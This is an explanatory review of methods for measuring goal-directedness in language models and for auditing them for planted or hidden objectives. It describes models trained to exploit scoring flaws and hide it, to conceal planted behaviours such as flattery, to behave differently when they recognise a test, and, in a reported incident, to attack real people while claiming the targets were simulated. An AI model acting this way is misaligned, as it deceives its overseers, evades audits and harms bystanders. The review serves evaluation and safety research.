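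The remedy is to list candidate objectives and look for situations where they predict different acts. Here is where three candidates predict the program will stop:

| Candidate | Start at 0 | Start at 2 | Start at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Get to 5, but with only three steps available | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Take three steps to the right | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Starting the program at 2 tests whether it is aiming for 3, but only starting it at 4 separates all three candidates. The middle row also shows that ability matters, because from 0, a program that aims for 5 but runs out of steps ends up exactly where a program that aims for 3 does.

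The evaluator then has to check the surviving candidate on situations that weren't used to choose it. Suppose a program moves left or right at random for five turns. There are 32 possible sequences, so an evaluator with 32 candidate objectives, one for each sequence, will always find one that fits. Predictions based on that objective will be right about half the time on the next five turns.

A candidate that passes this check has only done better than the others on the list, and the real objective may be one that nobody proposed. Some objectives would also produce the same behaviour in every situation an evaluator can create, and differ only in one that nobody can safely set up, such as control of a real power grid.

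### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this kind of prediction. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The system may pursue the goal imperfectly, so they consider agents at every level of competence, each as random as that level allows, and use the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

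Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable, although a minus sign could be added to its score to distinguish the two.

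When the goal is unknown, a program can search a family of goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid with agents that behaved optimally. As they enlarged the goal area, goal-directedness towards the true goal fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. The search still produced high scores, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the true one.

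The search needs limits, because any fixed behaviour perfectly fits the goal of behaving that way. A language model, for example, would get the maximum score for the goal of writing whatever it writes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes rather than actions. The score then depends on which outcomes the measurer thinks to include, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

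They also prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. This makes means hard to tell from ends. For example, if money is the only way to get a hospital built, someone who wants the hospital will look at least as intent on the money. Offering them a finished hospital for free would separate the two goals.

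### Allowing for what a model can do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure whether a model makes full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error. To test its ability, researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block as carefully as it had in that test.

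Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, careful measurement would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly even at its best can still score 1. The formula therefore separates bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a failure to use it, which look identical in the finished towers.

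The team tested eight models in spring 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. Most fell short of 1 on at least some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something more general than skill with towers.

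This measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that stops after one measurement could be succeeding at that objective instead. A low score would be a clue that such an objective exists but would not identify it. The measure would also miss a model that held back on every task. If the model measured carelessly in the single-block test too, the estimate of its ability would drop and its score would rise towards 1.

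### Combining behaviour with internal activity

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes, some open and some like mazes.

They first rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, which kept the difficulty the same. A model following a habit such as "go right, then down" would do worse on some versions, but they found no statistically significant differences.

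A second set of grids separated two candidate objectives, reaching the goal and collecting keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first, which fits both. When the door was removed and the key became useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them 67% of the time. The stated goal explains most of this behaviour, but the model also had some tendency to collect keys it didn't need, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

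The team trained probes, small classifiers that read information from the model's internal activity. The better of two types correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids. The probes thus gave the team a rough map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it.

This map let the team check whether a wrong move was a sensible response to a wrong belief. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This suggests that some wrong moves followed from wrong beliefs, but some matches would occur by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall (87%) than the decoded grid (83%). The team got higher figures by allowing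 several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

Another probe, meant to detect the model's plan, predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time just before the model acted. It predicted all five of the next moves correctly at most 7% of the time, which is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing but too low to be much use as a warning.

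A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check whether the model used what the probes found, the team altered its internal activity directly and looked for changes in its moves. Altering a single layer at the places where the probes read had no effect. Altering all layers at once did change the moves, but only at certain points in the text. The evidence that these maps cause the model's behaviour is therefore weak.

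### The case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, the measures describe how well a particular mathematical model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples do little to undermine the measure from MacDermott and colleagues. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. The measure gives every behaviour a score of zero in this case. That seems right, because if nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, its movements are no evidence about whether it is looking for some.

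Their argument about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or relief from hunger. An experimenter can test each possibility by swapping the cheese for something else, but there will always be a finer distinction left to test. Arghal and colleagues similarly concede that experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, given strong assumptions such as perfectly optimal behaviour, but that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

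This rules out finding the one true description of a goal, but some descriptions are still better than others because they correctly predict new behaviour. Not every distinction between descriptions matters. Someone protecting a cheese shop needs to know whether the mouse will come in, and "any cheese" and "relief from hunger" both predict that it will.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be read from a model's internals, since different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. A classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance.

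Their conclusion is broader than that result supports. Weights are the fixed numbers inside a network, and networks with very different weights can behave identically. Probes like those of Arghal and colleagues use the activity that a particular input produces, which can be informative even when the weights are not. Running each small network on some examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned.

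Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures could be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. They would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations, without trying to name the agents' goals. But a simulation also covers only the situations that someone thought to include.

### Planted objectives

Researchers can test a method for finding hidden objectives by training a model to have a particular objective and asking somebody else to find it. They know the right answer, so they can score the attempts.

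In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal this, and three of the four teams investigating it found the objective. Such games are hard to repeat because investigators who have learned the answer can't play again.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four models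 per behaviour.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it listed ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was correct. The team ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool | Success rate |
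|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

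Success depended as much on how the team had trained the model as on the tool. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but only 22.2% for those trained on conversations with the stronger one. On that hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it slightly wherever concealment was stronger.

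Several tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the model to continue plain text, it never did. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. One tool identified features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent didn't connect the two.

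The investigator's errors are also partly consistent across runs. The agent with chat alone found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but found one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 runs would almost certainly find any behaviour at least once, but repeating the same audit would do little for behaviours like the second one. Changing the tool helped much more. With each of two helper-based tools, the agent found the opposition to regulation in 15 of 16 runs.

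These success rates don't show how well the agent would do in a real audit. It had ten guesses, so an agent that named the same ten common faults every time would sometimes be right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none. Llama also has quirks of its own even without a planted behaviour, so the agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it.

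### Testing how readily a model picks up a behaviour

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by training a model on examples of it while allowing only a small, random fraction of the model's adjustable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need less change to show it everywhere. At intermediate fractions, usually 3% to 25%, a model with the behaviour tends to learn more from this training than a comparison model without it. If too few parameters can change, neither model learns anything, and if all of them can, both learn.

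The team first built five models that misbehaved only in certain contexts. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish them from well-behaved comparison models, but limited training distinguished all five. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training that could change only 5% of the model's parameters brought this behaviour to 64% of the level that full training produced. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%.

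For a more independent test, the team used smaller versions of the *AuditBench* models, based on Qwen3-14B. They first checked whether the planted behaviours were present, using preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour more than half the time when given prompts designed to elicit it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Only 7 of the 13 models passed.

The other six may have had a weaker form of the behaviour, or the prompts may not have brought it out. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked the larger Llama models themselves, and all 56 showed their behaviour more than the untrained model did, but that is an easier standard to meet. As with a wrong answer key, a good auditor's score will be too low if training failed to plant the objective. Suppose six of the 13 models lack the behaviour, and an auditor finds it in six of the seven that have it. Its success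 rate is 86% on those seven, but it would appear to be 46% on all 13.

Limited training distinguished all seven remaining models from the original, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviour rather than instances of it. For the model that opposed AI regulation, for example, the examples argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 60%, and these were the models whose behaviour was clearest.

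The method requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't show when the behaviour would occur. The best fraction of parameters varied between experiments, and an auditor would have to choose it without knowing the answer. Kane and colleagues didn't measure how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

### What a clean audit shows

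Those two rates determine how much an audit can tell us. Suppose an audit detects 60% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm for 10% of models without one. Suppose also that, before the audit, 5% of models like this one have a hidden objective. Out of 1,000 such models, we would expect:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No hidden objective | 95 | 855 | 950 |
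| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

After a clean result, the chance of a hidden objective is 20/875, or about 2%, which is roughly half the chance before the test. After an alarm it is 30/125, or 24%, so most alarms are false.

A second clean result would lower the chance of a hidden objective to about 1% if the two audits missed different objectives. If the second audit had the same blind spots as the first, the chance would hardly change. The chance also depends on the starting figure, which is usually a judgement. If that figure were 30% instead of 5%, the chance after one clean result would be 16%.

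Measuring an audit's false-alarm rate requires harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, their test of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither harmless one. With so few models, the detection and false-alarm rates remain very uncertain. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both in one test out of four.

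### From planted objectives to natural ones

Developers mostly worry about objectives that might arise by accident in ordinary training, and these could be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while an objective that develops over months of varied training may be more spread out. On the other hand, they trained their models not to confess, and a model with an accidental objective might have had no such training.

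Evidence from 2026 suggests caution about relying on audits. The saboteurs in Anthropic's January test had not been trained to conceal their aims, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. Later that year, Anthropic wrote in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviours involved.

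In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Auditors who relied on the model's answers would have been misled about how it would behave.

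Success at finding planted objectives is therefore better evidence for comparing auditing tools than for concluding that a particular model has no hidden objective. Even the comparison may not hold for other models, since the tools that worked best on models trained on documents helped little or not at all on the hardest models.

### When a model suspects a test

The error that matters here is the one in real use. Tests can estimate it only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently.

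According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy think tank, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading what a model writes is therefore a poor way to find out whether it suspects a test. To interpret the 80%, we would also need to know how often the model mistakes real use for a test, because a model that took everything for a test would identify every test but have no reason to behave differently in real use.

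Suppose a model acts on a hidden objective in 10% of its opportunities, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will then misbehave in 2% of tests. Running more tests makes the estimate of 2% more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to 10%. For the same reason, a deceptive model that misbehaves only when nobody is checking adds nothing to the measured bias.

If the model recognises 80% of audits and reveals nothing about its objective in them, the detection rate in the earlier example falls from 60% to 12%. An audit that finds nothing then lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 5% to 4.9%.

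Test awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed the July incident, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. Anthropic favours better training as the explanation and says it has some evidence for this, but greater awareness of being tested is also a possible explanation. Good behaviour in the tests fits both, so telling them apart requires a situation where they would lead to different behaviour, such as a test that the model mistakes for real use. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception in AI models, expects test awareness to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

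Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. A model might excuse an attack by reasoning that the victims are simulated, but it could also mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

Monitoring models in real use avoids relying on tests, since the cases come from the population of real uses. Usually, another model reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.
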